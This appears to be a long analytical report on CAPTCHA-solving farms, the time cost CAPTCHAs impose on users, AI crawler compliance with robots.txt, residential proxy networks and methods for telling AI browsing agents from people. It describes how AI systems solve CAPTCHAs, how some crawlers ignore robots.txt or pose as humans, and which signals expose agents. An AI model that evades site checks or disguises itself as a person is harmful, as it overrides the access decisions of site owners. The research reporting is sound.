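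2Captcha seems to have changed how it solves CAPTCHAs. Going by Woods's figures, a worker there needed about 20 seconds for a reCAPTCHA in 2021. In the 2026 tests, the company returned answers to the same type of puzzle in 11 to 14 seconds, including any wait. The consultancy AIMultiple reports that 2Captcha, which began with a large network of human solvers, has invested in AI. The hardest picture puzzles took 2Captcha more than a minute and a half, and Ousat and colleagues suggest that these may still require people or more specialized software.

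*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a defense against CAPTCHA farms, maintains that human solving persists at a stable $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The range is the same as in 2023, but a stable price is weak evidence of who does the work. 2Captcha's highest price for reCAPTCHAs was $2.99 in 2021 and 2023, and its highest price overall was still $2.99 in 2026. If software now solves most of these puzzles, the company has kept what it saves on wages instead of passing the savings on to customers.

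Low wages probably slowed the switch from human workers to software. 2Captcha paid people between $0.26 and $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and at the list prices in the previous section, even the cheapest commercial model would not clearly be cheaper. A retailer would save money mainly by using specialized software or running an open model on its own machines.

A count of worker accounts would not show how many people still solve CAPTCHAs for pay. Anyone can join 2Captcha as a worker. For *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) opened an account there and had their AI system work on the tasks. Other account holders could do the same and collect the pay.

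### Does friction create jobs?

CAPTCHAs arguably do some good by giving work to people in poor countries. Woods calls solving them "a real source of income for many people", though the income is small.

In 2010 the solving industry could handle about a million CAPTCHAs a day. At that volume and the rates of the time, the entire workforce would have earned a total of $500 to $1,000 a day. At 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle, that volume would have kept about 350 to 450 people busy for eight hours a day, though many more probably worked part-time.

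The market has since grown. As a rough check, if customers had spent all the money in the 2022 estimate by Gao and colleagues on CAPTCHA solutions, and 40% of it had reached the workers, it would have paid between 3,200 and 85,000 people $2 a day for 300 days a year. The true number of workers for account registration must be lower, because much of the money went on phone codes and IP addresses. But the estimate also leaves out solutions that customers bought for other purposes, such as ticket sales.

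How bad the pay is depends on what other work the solvers could get. *Dirty Jobs* cites an estimate that people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, earned an average of $5 an hour, 14 to 36 times the 2010 wage for solving CAPTCHAs. Freelancers who bid on the researchers' job postings asked about $3 for a 500-word article. Someone solving CAPTCHAs at $1 per thousand would have needed 8 to 11 hours to earn $3.

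But writing articles takes good English, so a local wage is a more useful comparison for people who cannot get work on such a marketplace. In 2010, Bangladesh set a minimum wage of 3,000 taka a month for garment workers, about $43, or roughly 21 cents an hour for a 48-hour week. Solving CAPTCHAs paid between two-thirds of that and nearly twice that, and people could do it at home at any hour. By 2021 the pay in dollars had fallen, and most people who still did the work presumably had few better options, so they would be worse off if it disappeared and nothing replaced it.

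Most of what customers pay doesn't reach these workers. In 2021, 2Captcha charged $0.75 per thousand text puzzles and paid the worker $0.30, or 40%. For reCAPTCHAs, it charged $2.99 and paid $1.01, or 34%. (F5 gives these shares as 4% and 3.4%, but its own prices show that it misplaced the decimal point.) The retailer must cover servers, payment fees and wrong answers from its share, though Woods describes its overheads as relatively low. The markup was even larger in the account market, where one supplier in *Dirty Jobs* hired others to make webmail accounts for $10 to $20 per thousand and sold accounts in its own shop for $200 per thousand.

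The larger problem with the claim is where the money comes from. Researchers at Google (2015) argue that every part of the underground economy ultimately gets its money from people outside it, who buy counterfeit goods, fall for scams or have money stolen from their bank accounts. On this view, the solver's wage comes out of those people's losses. A customer who pays $2.99 for a thousand solutions expects to earn more than that from them, so the worker receives at most a third of the sum taken from the victims, and usually far less. The argument applies to most, but not all, of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues recorded. A firm that pays a farm in order to download public court records is spending its own money, and the CAPTCHA is an extra cost of reaching the records.

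The workers' interests also conflict with the purpose of the test. Solvers' wages are a large part of what an attacker pays to get past a CAPTCHA, so the barrier is weakest where people will work for the least. If reCAPTCHA solvers had earned $5 an hour in 2021, at 20 seconds per puzzle, their wages alone would have cost about $28 per thousand solutions, more than nine times what customers paid. Software that solves CAPTCHAs for less than the current wage would eliminate the jobs and lower attackers' costs further.

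## What do the barriers cost ordinary users?

CAPTCHA farms pay people about a tenth of a cent to solve a picture puzzle. Ordinary visitors solve the same puzzles for free when they open an account or reset a password. Since others do this for a living, it is reasonable to treat the visitors' effort as unpaid work and estimate how much of it they do.

### How long CAPTCHAs take

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, tried to open accounts on the 200 most popular websites to see which puzzles people encounter, and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They then paid 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew what the study was about, while the other half thought they were testing account forms and saw a CAPTCHA each time they clicked "submit". Searles and Tsudik give the average solving times in *Observing CAPTCHAS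 “in the Wild”*.

| Type of CAPTCHA | Seconds, when expecting CAPTCHAs | Seconds, when filling in forms |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox (easy setting) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Distorted text (simple) | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| reCAPTCHA images (easy setting) | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| hCaptcha images (easy setting) | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| Arkose: rotate an object | 18.1 | 28.1 |
| Geetest: slide a puzzle piece | 28.2 | 30.4 |
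| hCaptcha images (difficult setting) | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Arkose: pick the upright object | 34.8 | 42.8 |

CAPTCHAs took 27% longer on average when they interrupted participants who were filling in a form, although these participants also had more to do and may have been less focused. Participants rated slider and rotation puzzles among the most enjoyable, even though these took longer than distorted text. They solved 71% to 81% of the image puzzles correctly, whereas programs in earlier research solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's and 98% of hCaptcha's.

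A second study, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, timed people who were trying to create or recover computing accounts at the University of California, Irvine. The university added reCAPTCHA v2 to its account page for the researchers. Over 13 months, more than 3,600 people solved 9,141 CAPTCHAs without knowing that they were in a study, taking 3.53 seconds on average. About 80% of sessions required only a click on the checkbox, and the rest included images. Google does not tell site owners which sessions included images, so the researchers assumed that the slowest fifth did. On that assumption, checkbox-only sessions averaged 1.85 seconds and image sessions averaged 10.3 seconds, and the image sessions accounted for 58% of the total time.

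These times are probably close to a best case, because most of the users were students and most were near the university's servers. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the Mechanical Turk workers took about 2.5 times as long to do the same tests while creating accounts.

### Who gives up

The Irvine students needed their accounts, so they could not give up. To measure how many people do, Searles and colleagues ran a follow-up on Mechanical Turk, in which 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) quit before solving all ten CAPTCHAs. The rate was 38% among people given a form-filling task and 21% among those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The paper describes the first group as 120% more likely to quit, but that figure compares the number of people who quit in each group, and more people had started the form-filling task.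 Based on the rates, the first group was 76% more likely to quit.

Doubling the pay cut the form-fillers' abandonment rate from 45% to 28% but raised the other group's from 18% to 24%, so the effect of pay is unclear. A real website usually shows one CAPTCHA instead of ten, so the share of form-fillers who left at the first one, 17%, is more relevant. Even that is probably too high for most sites, because these workers had nine more forms to complete and no use for the accounts. Neither study shows how realistic the earlier example is, in which the shop lost one buyer in 200.

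### How many hours in total?

The Irvine study includes a widely quoted estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion in wages. The paper's introduction attributes the whole total to version 2, but the calculation also covers version 1, the distorted-text test. It assumes 100 million tests a day for both versions. Version 1 accounts for 497 million hours (five years at 9.8 seconds per test) and version 2 for 322 million (nine years at 3.53 seconds). The researchers valued each hour at $7.50, slightly above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and concede that an economist would find the analysis amateurish.

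The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Million hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 819 | $6.1 billion |
| Version 2 only | 322 | $2.4 billion |
| Version 1 had 50 million tests a day | 570 | $4.3 billion |
| Version 2 had 300 million tests a day | 1,460 | $11.0 billion |
| Version 2 took 9.2 seconds | 1,330 | $10.0 billion |
| Version 2 took 32 seconds | 3,420 | $25.6 billion |
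| An hour is worth $2 | 819 | $1.6 billion |
| An hour is worth $15 | 819 | $12.3 billion |

The 9.2-second figure combines the Mechanical Turk form-fillers' times with Irvine's share of image tests. The 32-second figure is Cloudflare's average for completing a CAPTCHA, cited in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C. Applying that average to every session almost certainly overstates the time users spend, since most people only click a box.

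The weakest assumption is the number of tests, 100 million a day. It comes from a 2010 Google help page, and the paper describes it sometimes as daily users and sometimes as daily tests. Users solved only 1.2 billion reCAPTCHAs in the service's first year, or about 3 million a day, so the figure is probably too high for 2009. It may be too low for later years, because Google has since referred to "hundreds of millions" of CAPTCHAs a day. The total could therefore be several times too high or too low.

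A wage is also an imperfect way to value a few seconds that nobody could have sold to an employer. The total doesn't subtract the losses from spam and fraud that the tests prevented. Searles and colleagues argue that the tests prevented little, because programs can pass reCAPTCHA v2, and they recommend abandoning it. But even a test that programs can pass may deter the least profitable abuse.

### What users pay compared with abusers

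If a CAPTCHA takes *t* seconds and the user's time is worth *w* dollars an hour, it costs the user *wt*/3,600 dollars. At $15 an hour, ten seconds cost about 4 cents. An abuser can buy the solution from a CAPTCHA-solving farm for 0.1 to 0.4 cents, so the barrier costs the legitimate user 10 to 40 times as much as it costs the abuser.

The ratio depends on the puzzle and on the value of the user's time. It falls to between 4 and 15 at Irvine's average of 3.53 seconds, and to between 2 and 8 for a checkbox alone. For a ten-second puzzle, the two costs are equal only if the user's time is worth between $0.36 and $1.44 an hour.

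The researchers in the Mechanical Turk study doubled everyone's pay after realizing that they had paid less than the US minimum wage. People who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs received a total of 60 cents for ten CAPTCHAs and a short questionnaire. That is 6 cents per CAPTCHA, about 60 times what 2Captcha paid its workers for an image puzzle.

Most sites also have more legitimate users than abusers. If nine out of ten sign-ups are genuine, a site that shows everyone a ten-second puzzle takes about 38 cents' worth of legitimate users' time for every 0.1 to 0.4 cents it costs an abuser. The puzzle can still be worthwhile, because a tenth of a cent can matter to a spammer, while a customer who wants the account will hardly notice losing 4 cents' worth of time.

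### What happened to the answers

reCAPTCHA's inventors wanted to put this time to use. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon University publicized Luis von Ahn's estimate that people were losing more than 150,000 hours a day to CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, explained in 2008 how the tests helped to digitize old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to users beside a control word with a known answer. Anyone who typed the control word correctly was probably human, so their reading of the unknown word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win.

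On a sample of 50 *New York Times* articles, this method got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard program. The first year's answers were enough to complete about 17,600 books. Users spent about 4.4 million hours on the tests, at 13 seconds each. Professional typists would have needed about 1 million hours, a little under a quarter as long, assuming 60 words a minute and two people typing every page to catch errors. At $7.50 an hour, their work would have cost about $7 million. Users spent no extra time on the transcription, because a reCAPTCHA took no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA.

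In 2012 Google began moving reCAPTCHA from scanned words to Street View pictures. According to a Google statement quoted by W3C, the answers help to label images and build machine learning datasets, which improve its maps. Google has not published what this work is worth. Searles and colleagues estimate that selling all the labels once would bring in $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion, based on the $35 to $129 per thousand Google charged for labeling data. But about three-quarters of the 250 billion answers in that estimate are words that users typed for version 1. The image labels alone would bring in $2.3 billion to $8.5 billion, or less if each label needs several people's answers, as the scanned words did. Google's prices are also not evidence that it ever sold reCAPTCHA labels.

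### Who bears more of the burden

Screen readers, the programs that read web pages aloud to blind people, cannot read distorted text in a picture. A written description of that text would give bots the answer too. W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore allow CAPTCHAs if the site also offers a version for another sense, usually hearing. Irish design guidance, universaldesign.ie's *Where possible, avoid the use of CAPTCHAs*, also recommends more than one format when a site cannot do without the test.

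The audio version is a poor substitute because noise obscures the words and users often have to replay it. In a 2009 study by Bigham and Cavender, summarized by Searles and colleagues, blind participants took 50.9 seconds per CAPTCHA, and people got only 39% to 43% of audio CAPTCHAs right. At a 40% success rate, a person needs two and a half attempts on average, which take about two minutes. At $15 an hour, that time is worth 53 cents, more than 100 times what a CAPTCHA-solving farm charges. According to W3C, reCAPTCHA sometimes doesn't provide the audio version and instead displays a message that the user's computer or network may be sending automated queries.

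CAPTCHAs ranked as the most problematic feature of the web "by a notable margin" in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, which covered 1,539 people in December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as the others to name them. About 5% of respondents were both blind and deaf or hard of hearing, so they may not have been able to use either visual or audio CAPTCHAs. The sample was not random, but CAPTCHAs have topped the list for years. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from summer 2026, 40.6% of respondents said they commonly used AI for guidance in performing online tasks. If that help comes from a browsing agent, a defense against agents may shut out the user as well.

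Older people take longer to solve CAPTCHAs, especially hard ones. According to Searles and Tsudik's trend lines, a 65-year-old needs about 11 seconds more than a 25-year-old for hCaptcha's difficult images, but less than half a second more for a reCAPTCHA checkbox. Only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or older, and all of them were comfortable enough online to find work there, so the real gap may be larger.

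Language also affects how often users fail. Von Ahn and colleagues found that users in English-speaking countries failed 2.6% to 2.9% of tests, while users elsewhere failed up to 7.4%, depending on the country.

Privacy tools can also lead to more tests. W3C reports that private browsing or blocking cookies can cause reCAPTCHA to give many users of assistive technology a traditional puzzle instead of the checkbox. People on a shared connection may face extra tests because of what others on the network have done. How much time these extra tests take is unknown. Even for Tor, a browser that hides its users' IP addresses, Searles and colleagues call the evidence of more frequent and harder CAPTCHAs anecdotal.

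### Invisible scoring and tracking

Companies that sell behavioral scoring respond to many of these complaints by saying that most people no longer need to solve anything. The Irvine results partly support them. If a site used an invisible score and showed a 10.3-second image test to only 5% of visitors, the average time spent would be about half a second per visit, 85% less than at Irvine. W3C welcomes invisible tests because a visitor who never sees a puzzle cannot fail it. But the people who still get puzzles are not a random sample, and they are likely to include users of assistive technology who were wrongly flagged as bots. Google advises sites to respond to an uncertain score with something other than a traditional CAPTCHA, but the decision is up to each site owner.

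Scoring also requires information about the visitor. According to W3C, the data used by the reCAPTCHA checkbox includes the cookies Google placed over the previous six months, the browser's plugins and every click on the page. W3C expects version 3 to trust people who are logged in to a Google service, so users could avoid tests more easily by letting Google track them. Disabled people may have a further reason to object, because the way someone navigates a page can reveal a disability, and many prefer to choose when to disclose theirs.

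The best-known estimate of what this tracking is worth is not credible. Searles and colleagues multiplied 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the value of a cookie over its lifetime, and got $888 billion. One cookie can last through many sessions, so this counts the same cookies repeatedly. The result averages almost $100 billion a year over nine years, while by the paper's own figures the whole US market for third-party audience data was worth $22 billion in 2021. Searles and colleagues also suggest that reCAPTCHA's true purpose is to collect cookies and labels, but Google's ability to profit from them does not prove that this is why it runs the service.

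Sites can test users less often without tracking them. W3C describes Privacy Pass, a browser extension that gives a person anonymous tokens for solving one CAPTCHA. The browser uses these tokens in place of later tests, but someone who cannot solve the first CAPTCHA gets none.

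## Who bears the cost of the fight over web scraping?

Visitors lose time to a site's defenses. When the owner tries to stop scrapers, which copy pages in bulk, the fight also burdens the site's staff, as well as households that may never have visited it.

The dispute tends to run in a cycle. A site owner lists unwanted crawlers in robots.txt. Some crawlers ignore the file, so the owner blocks their IP addresses. Scrapers who still want the pages pay for addresses that appear to belong to ordinary homes, and the owner responds by checking every visitor more closely.

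### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled test of three increasingly strict robots.txt files on a busy website at Duke University, using each for two weeks. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most of them to one section, and the third banned most of them from the whole site. Average compliance, weighted toward busier bots, was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single section and 26% for the ban.

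The researchers concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But a crawler that visits rarely will pass the test for the 30-second delay whether or not it follows the rule, and many crawlers already waited that long between requests before the rule existed. Crawlers from some of the best-known AI companies also obeyed the full ban better than the delay.

| Crawler | Company | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Obeyed full ban |
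|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The averages are low in large part because of software with no well-known company behind it. Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are common scraping tools, scored 1% under the full ban. The scores of named crawlers are also uncertain, because any program can use a name like Applebot. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the violations to such impostors.

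*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a smaller test, in which two websites used robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers for six months. Kim and colleagues report that seven AI crawlers visited, and that the six whose companies had promised to obey robots.txt did so. The seventh, Bytespider, whose owner had made no such promise, did not. Together, the two tests suggest that robots.txt works on many companies that have publicly committed to it, though not all, and does little to stop anonymous scrapers.

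Even crawlers that follow robots.txt may be slow to pick up changes to it. Google's standard is to check the file every 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers in the Duke data checked it at least once a week.

### What crawling costs the sites

The best figures on crawler load come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. In April 2025 it reported that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. In a post republished by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the foundation attributed the growth largely to programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

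Bots make about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much of that traffic as a person's. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of Wikimedia Foundation slides, attributes the difference to caching. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centers around the world, and these often answer readers' requests. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of their requests go to one of the two main data centers.

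The amount of data a crawler downloads is a poor measure of the burden it puts on a website. On the 36 Duke websites that Kim and colleagues monitored, known bots made 42% of visits but downloaded only 27% of the data, about 17 gigabytes in 40 days. Apple's crawler and that of the Chinese search engine Yisou together made almost a third of all visits. Each made about the same number, but Apple's downloaded a fortieth as much data as Yisou's.

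The Wikimedia Foundation built its systems to absorb sudden surges of readers, such as the one on May 8, 2025, when the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. A constant load from bots leaves less room for such surges. Staff also have to deal with the bots, which the foundation says takes "a significant amount of our time and resources." In a later notice to developers, it called the load unsustainable and said it wanted fewer unidentified requests to its programming interfaces, where they made up about 33% of the total.

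Bots disguised as people make it hard for a site to know how many readers it has, and correcting the count takes extra work. Wikipedia seemed to gain many human readers in May and June 2025, a large part of them from Brazil. According to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, the Wikimedia Foundation updated its detection system, re-evaluated its figures for March to August, and found that much of the increase came from bots built to pass as people. Sites also pay to serve these bots.

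Smaller hosts have fewer people to do this work. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with aggressive AI crawlers, and that suing, as some companies have done, is not practical for them. The digital rights group EFF advises site owners to cache pages, replace database-driven pages with static ones, and limit the rate of requests. These measures help against any heavy load, but someone has to set them up and maintain them. EFF also warns that rate limits are hard to apply when a scraper spreads its requests over many IP addresses.

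### The households whose connections are for rent

Scrapers can get household IP addresses from a residential proxy network, which sells the use of home internet connections. A scraper's request passes through a device in someone's home, so the website sees that household's IP address. A website owner who blocks the address also blocks the people who live there.

Many people whose devices are used in residential proxy networks never agreed to this. In July 2026, Google acted with the FBI and others against the NetNut network, which Google estimated to include at least 2 million devices. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), NetNut recruited devices such as smart TVs and streaming boxes. A device can end up in such a network because it came with malware installed or because its owner downloaded an app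 with hidden proxy code. Other apps openly pay people for "unused bandwidth", so some participants consent, though they may not know what strangers will do with their connection.

The device's owner faces several risks. Websites may treat the household's own visits as suspicious, and its internet provider may block them. Outsiders may also be able to reach other devices on the home network. An attack that passes through the home's connection appears to come from the household.

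Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reported that, before acting against NetNut, Google took legal action in January 2026 to seize domains belonging to IPIDEA, which also used millions of consumer devices. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) quotes Google's description of the business as a "gray market" that "thrives on deception". Taking down one network has a limited effect because its operator can buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Google believes that many well-known proxy brands were already selling NetNut's network under their own names.

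It is unclear how much of this trade comes from scraping. Google's counts cover groups of hackers and spies. It saw 316 such groups using suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June 2026, and more than 550 using IPIDEA's in a week of January, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. A scraper that rents the same connections helps pay for a service that these groups also use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) urges policymakers to treat the networks as a security threat, and notes that many in Washington are still learning what these networks are.

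There is also no reliable market price, and Google gives none for NetNut, but a rough estimate is possible. Known bots at Duke downloaded about 53 kilobytes per visit. If a network charged $1 per gigabyte, the data for a thousand such visits would cost about 5 cents. The price would have to reach about $19 per gigabyte for a thousand visits to cost $1, the least that CAPTCHA farms charged for a thousand solutions in 2023. Sites with large pages or many images would cost more to scrape.

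### Blocking by default

Few small sites can keep up with this alone, so many leave the blocking to a company such as Cloudflare. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Until then, crawlers could enter unless the owner blocked them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Cloudflare's press release (2025) called the company the first internet infrastructure provider to make this change. About a fifth of the web uses its network, so its default settings affect many owners who may never look at them.

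*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), a study of sites that restrict AI crawlers, shows the effect of such settings. Of 14,638 sites that opted out of having their pages used to train Google's Gemini models, nearly two-thirds did so through a robots.txt file managed by Cloudflare, which disallows a whole list of AI crawlers with one click. The rest, including nearly all the large sites, had written the rule themselves. The number of sites that block AI therefore depends partly on how many use Cloudflare.

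The default has not reduced training's share of crawling, which rose from 22% of identified requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. These shares don't show how much total crawling grew or how many requests succeeded. Mixed-use crawlers made more than 36% of the June requests, and site owners can't stop them from collecting AI training data without also losing their other uses, such as search. Weiss and colleagues single out Google, which they say supplies about 88% of referrals to websites.

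Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them, so it gains when site owners see crawlers as a threat and access as something to sell. Weiss and colleagues, who work there, argue that blocking made content scarce and gave publishers leverage, and they cite more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The new default setting cannot explain all of these agreements, because the count begins about two years before the default changed. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the revenue publishers have lost, which carries some weight because their employer is building a market for licenses.

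Most publishers have no such income. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) studied 9,611 news and media publishers and notes that AI companies still don't pay for most of the access they get. Agreements with fifty of these publishers would cover about 0.5% of the group, although one agreement with a large company can include many titles.

Wikimedia has made paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. If it charged nothing, its donors would be paying to supply some of the world's richest companies. *Mining the commons* accepts that charging for heavy AI traffic is a reasonable way to recover costs, but warns about who will control access in future, comparing the deals to the enclosure of common land, in which private owners fenced off what everyone had shared.

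### What happened to publishers that blocked

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers may save on bandwidth and gain bargaining power, but it may also lose readers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) tried to measure that loss at 30 large news sites, using data up to May 2024. Because the sites began blocking at different times, mostly in 2023, Zhao and Berman could compare the change in traffic at each site when it began blocking with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked crawlers or never did.

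Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a site blocked crawlers. The estimate was similar in all three data sources, and traffic to sites that blocked and sites that didn't had not been diverging beforehand. When the researchers replaced the real blocking dates with random ones, the effect disappeared. Nineteen of the 24 sites that blocked had changed nothing else in their robots.txt around that time.

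The evidence is still thin. Only six sites never blocked AI crawlers, so the comparison relies heavily on sites that were about to block them. In the one data source that follows a panel of human users, the plausible range runs from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of a loss. The estimate has also changed a great deal between versions of the paper. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reported a 23% loss from an earlier version.

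The cause of the loss is also unclear. AI products sent few visitors to news sites before May 2024, so Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often and fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler doesn't erase what existing models have learned, so it's hard to explain a 7% loss within six weeks this way.

Blocking a search crawler has a more obvious effect, because AI search products need current pages to cite. Liu describes a 2026 study by Lin in which news sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking its training crawler. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, used monthly data on 8,082 news domains and found that blocking the AI search engine Perplexity cut the visits it sent to a site by 46% to 48%. This is the most reliable of the estimates because it compares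 2,309 sites that blocked with 5,427 that never did, but it covers only visits from Perplexity, not a site's total traffic.

About half of those visits continued despite the block. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* likewise reports a study in which AI systems kept citing sites that had blocked their crawlers. Possible reasons include copies in public archives and bots that ignore robots.txt, though neither fully explains the pattern.

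Liu studied what publishers do when they can leave Google's AI Overviews without a search penalty. AI Overviews are the generated answers that Google places above its search results. Two experiments cited by Liu found that they cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. Until 2026, a site could stay out of them only by giving up search traffic. After an order from the UK's competition authority, Google added a setting that removes a site from the answers without affecting its search ranking, and opened it to all sites on August 31, 2026.

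Almost no sites opted out of Google's AI Overviews. Liu followed about 22,000 sites that blocked AI crawlers and 180,000 that did not. A week after the change, more than 99.5% of the blockers with full records still appeared as sources in AI Overviews, and Liu found no sign of a later exodus by mid-November. Only a site's owner can see the opt-out setting, so Liu had to infer its use from missing citations, and eleven weeks is a short time. Even so, sites that had refused to supply training data evidently wanted to keep the visibility and clicks that a citation brings. A site that opts out by itself also achieves little, because Google can cite a competitor instead.

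### Who loses when blocking spreads

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. As a result, the text that remains freely available to AI companies is less reliable on average, which may also harm people who rely on chatbots for news.

Zhou and colleagues found such a decline in the sources available to ChatGPT and Perplexity. But AI products show users only some of the sources they can reach, and in 2025 all five products in the study still sent users to more factual sources, on average, than ordinary search did. There was a clearer change in which publishers benefited. When the share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site that remained open received about 52% more visits from Perplexity. These gains went almost entirely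 to the largest publishers.

Blocking also affects rival AI companies unequally. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies, because publishers are afraid to block the crawler that puts them in its search results. A smaller company without a search engine has to pay for access, do without it or disguise its scraper.

Archives and researchers use crawlers too, and they have less money than any of these companies. Zhao and Berman noticed that three News Corp sites added rules for archival crawlers around the time they blocked AI ones. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages for years, is blocked more widely, by about 70% of the sites in the citation study that PPC Land describes. Publishers have a reason to block it, since an investigation in November 2025 found that it had supplied AI developers with millions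 of paywalled articles despite publishers' objections. But blocking it also keeps new pages from people who use the archive for other purposes. Liu used Common Crawl to find out which sites were blocking AI, as did Zhou and colleagues.

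## How well can websites tell an AI agent from a person?

A site owner can often recognize a crawler by the number of pages it fetches. A browsing agent is harder to spot because it may open only a few pages, in an ordinary browser, for a real customer. In 2026 three groups of researchers reported that they could identify such agents almost perfectly in the laboratory. Commercial products did much worse in several tests, though some of those tests came from competing vendors. There is little public evidence on how often these products mistake people for agents.

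### What a site can observe

A site can draw on what the visitor declares, where the connection comes from, what the browser looks like and how the visitor behaves.

Every request includes a line of text that names the browser or program. Crawlers such as GPTBot usually give their own name, but many agents use a normal copy of Chrome and send Chrome's name. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests, which shows who runs it. Signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that don't do it: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern.

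The IP address can help to identify hosted agents, but it cannot separate a local agent from its user.

Browser characteristics, such as the encryption methods a browser offers when it connects, describe the software and the machine but not who is controlling them. When Wang and colleagues ran Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome on the same Mac, all three produced the same browser fingerprint.

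Behavior is more revealing, because people type, scroll and move the pointer less regularly than most agents do. But behavioral data takes time to collect, and control of a session can pass between a person and an agent, as when someone browses a shop and then asks an assistant to pay. Lee and Elmore, who work at Cloudflare, report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that sessions often shift from human to agent and back. In those sessions, "person" and "agent" are each correct for only part of the visit.

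### What the laboratory studies found

*FP-Agent*, published in May 2026, compared seven AI agents with people on a website built for the study, where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. The agents were Atlas and ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI, Claude for Chrome from Anthropic, Comet from Perplexity, Manus from Meta, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs, and 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 runs. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the runs and used it to sort the rest into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

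The June 2026 study *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* used only what a site can learn from a single visit, excluding behavioral data. Its 1,383 visits came from six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern), older automation tools, and the researchers. The researchers made their visits by hand on the same two Linux laptops that ran the local agents.

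Kang, Jeong and colleagues combined both approaches in *Whose Agent Are You?* (June 2026). They ran six agents 30 times each on seven test pages, had 30 volunteers visit the same pages, and added three conventional crawlers.

The table shows how well each kind of evidence identified the visitor. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of each class that the classifier found with the share of its labels that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

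| Evidence | *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 60% | – | – |
| Encryption setup | 45% | 77% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 86% | – |
| Request headers | – | 82% | – |
| Browser characteristics | 93% | – | 0.82 |
| Behavior | – | 100% | 0.999 |
| Everything combined | 99.3% | 100% | 1.00 |

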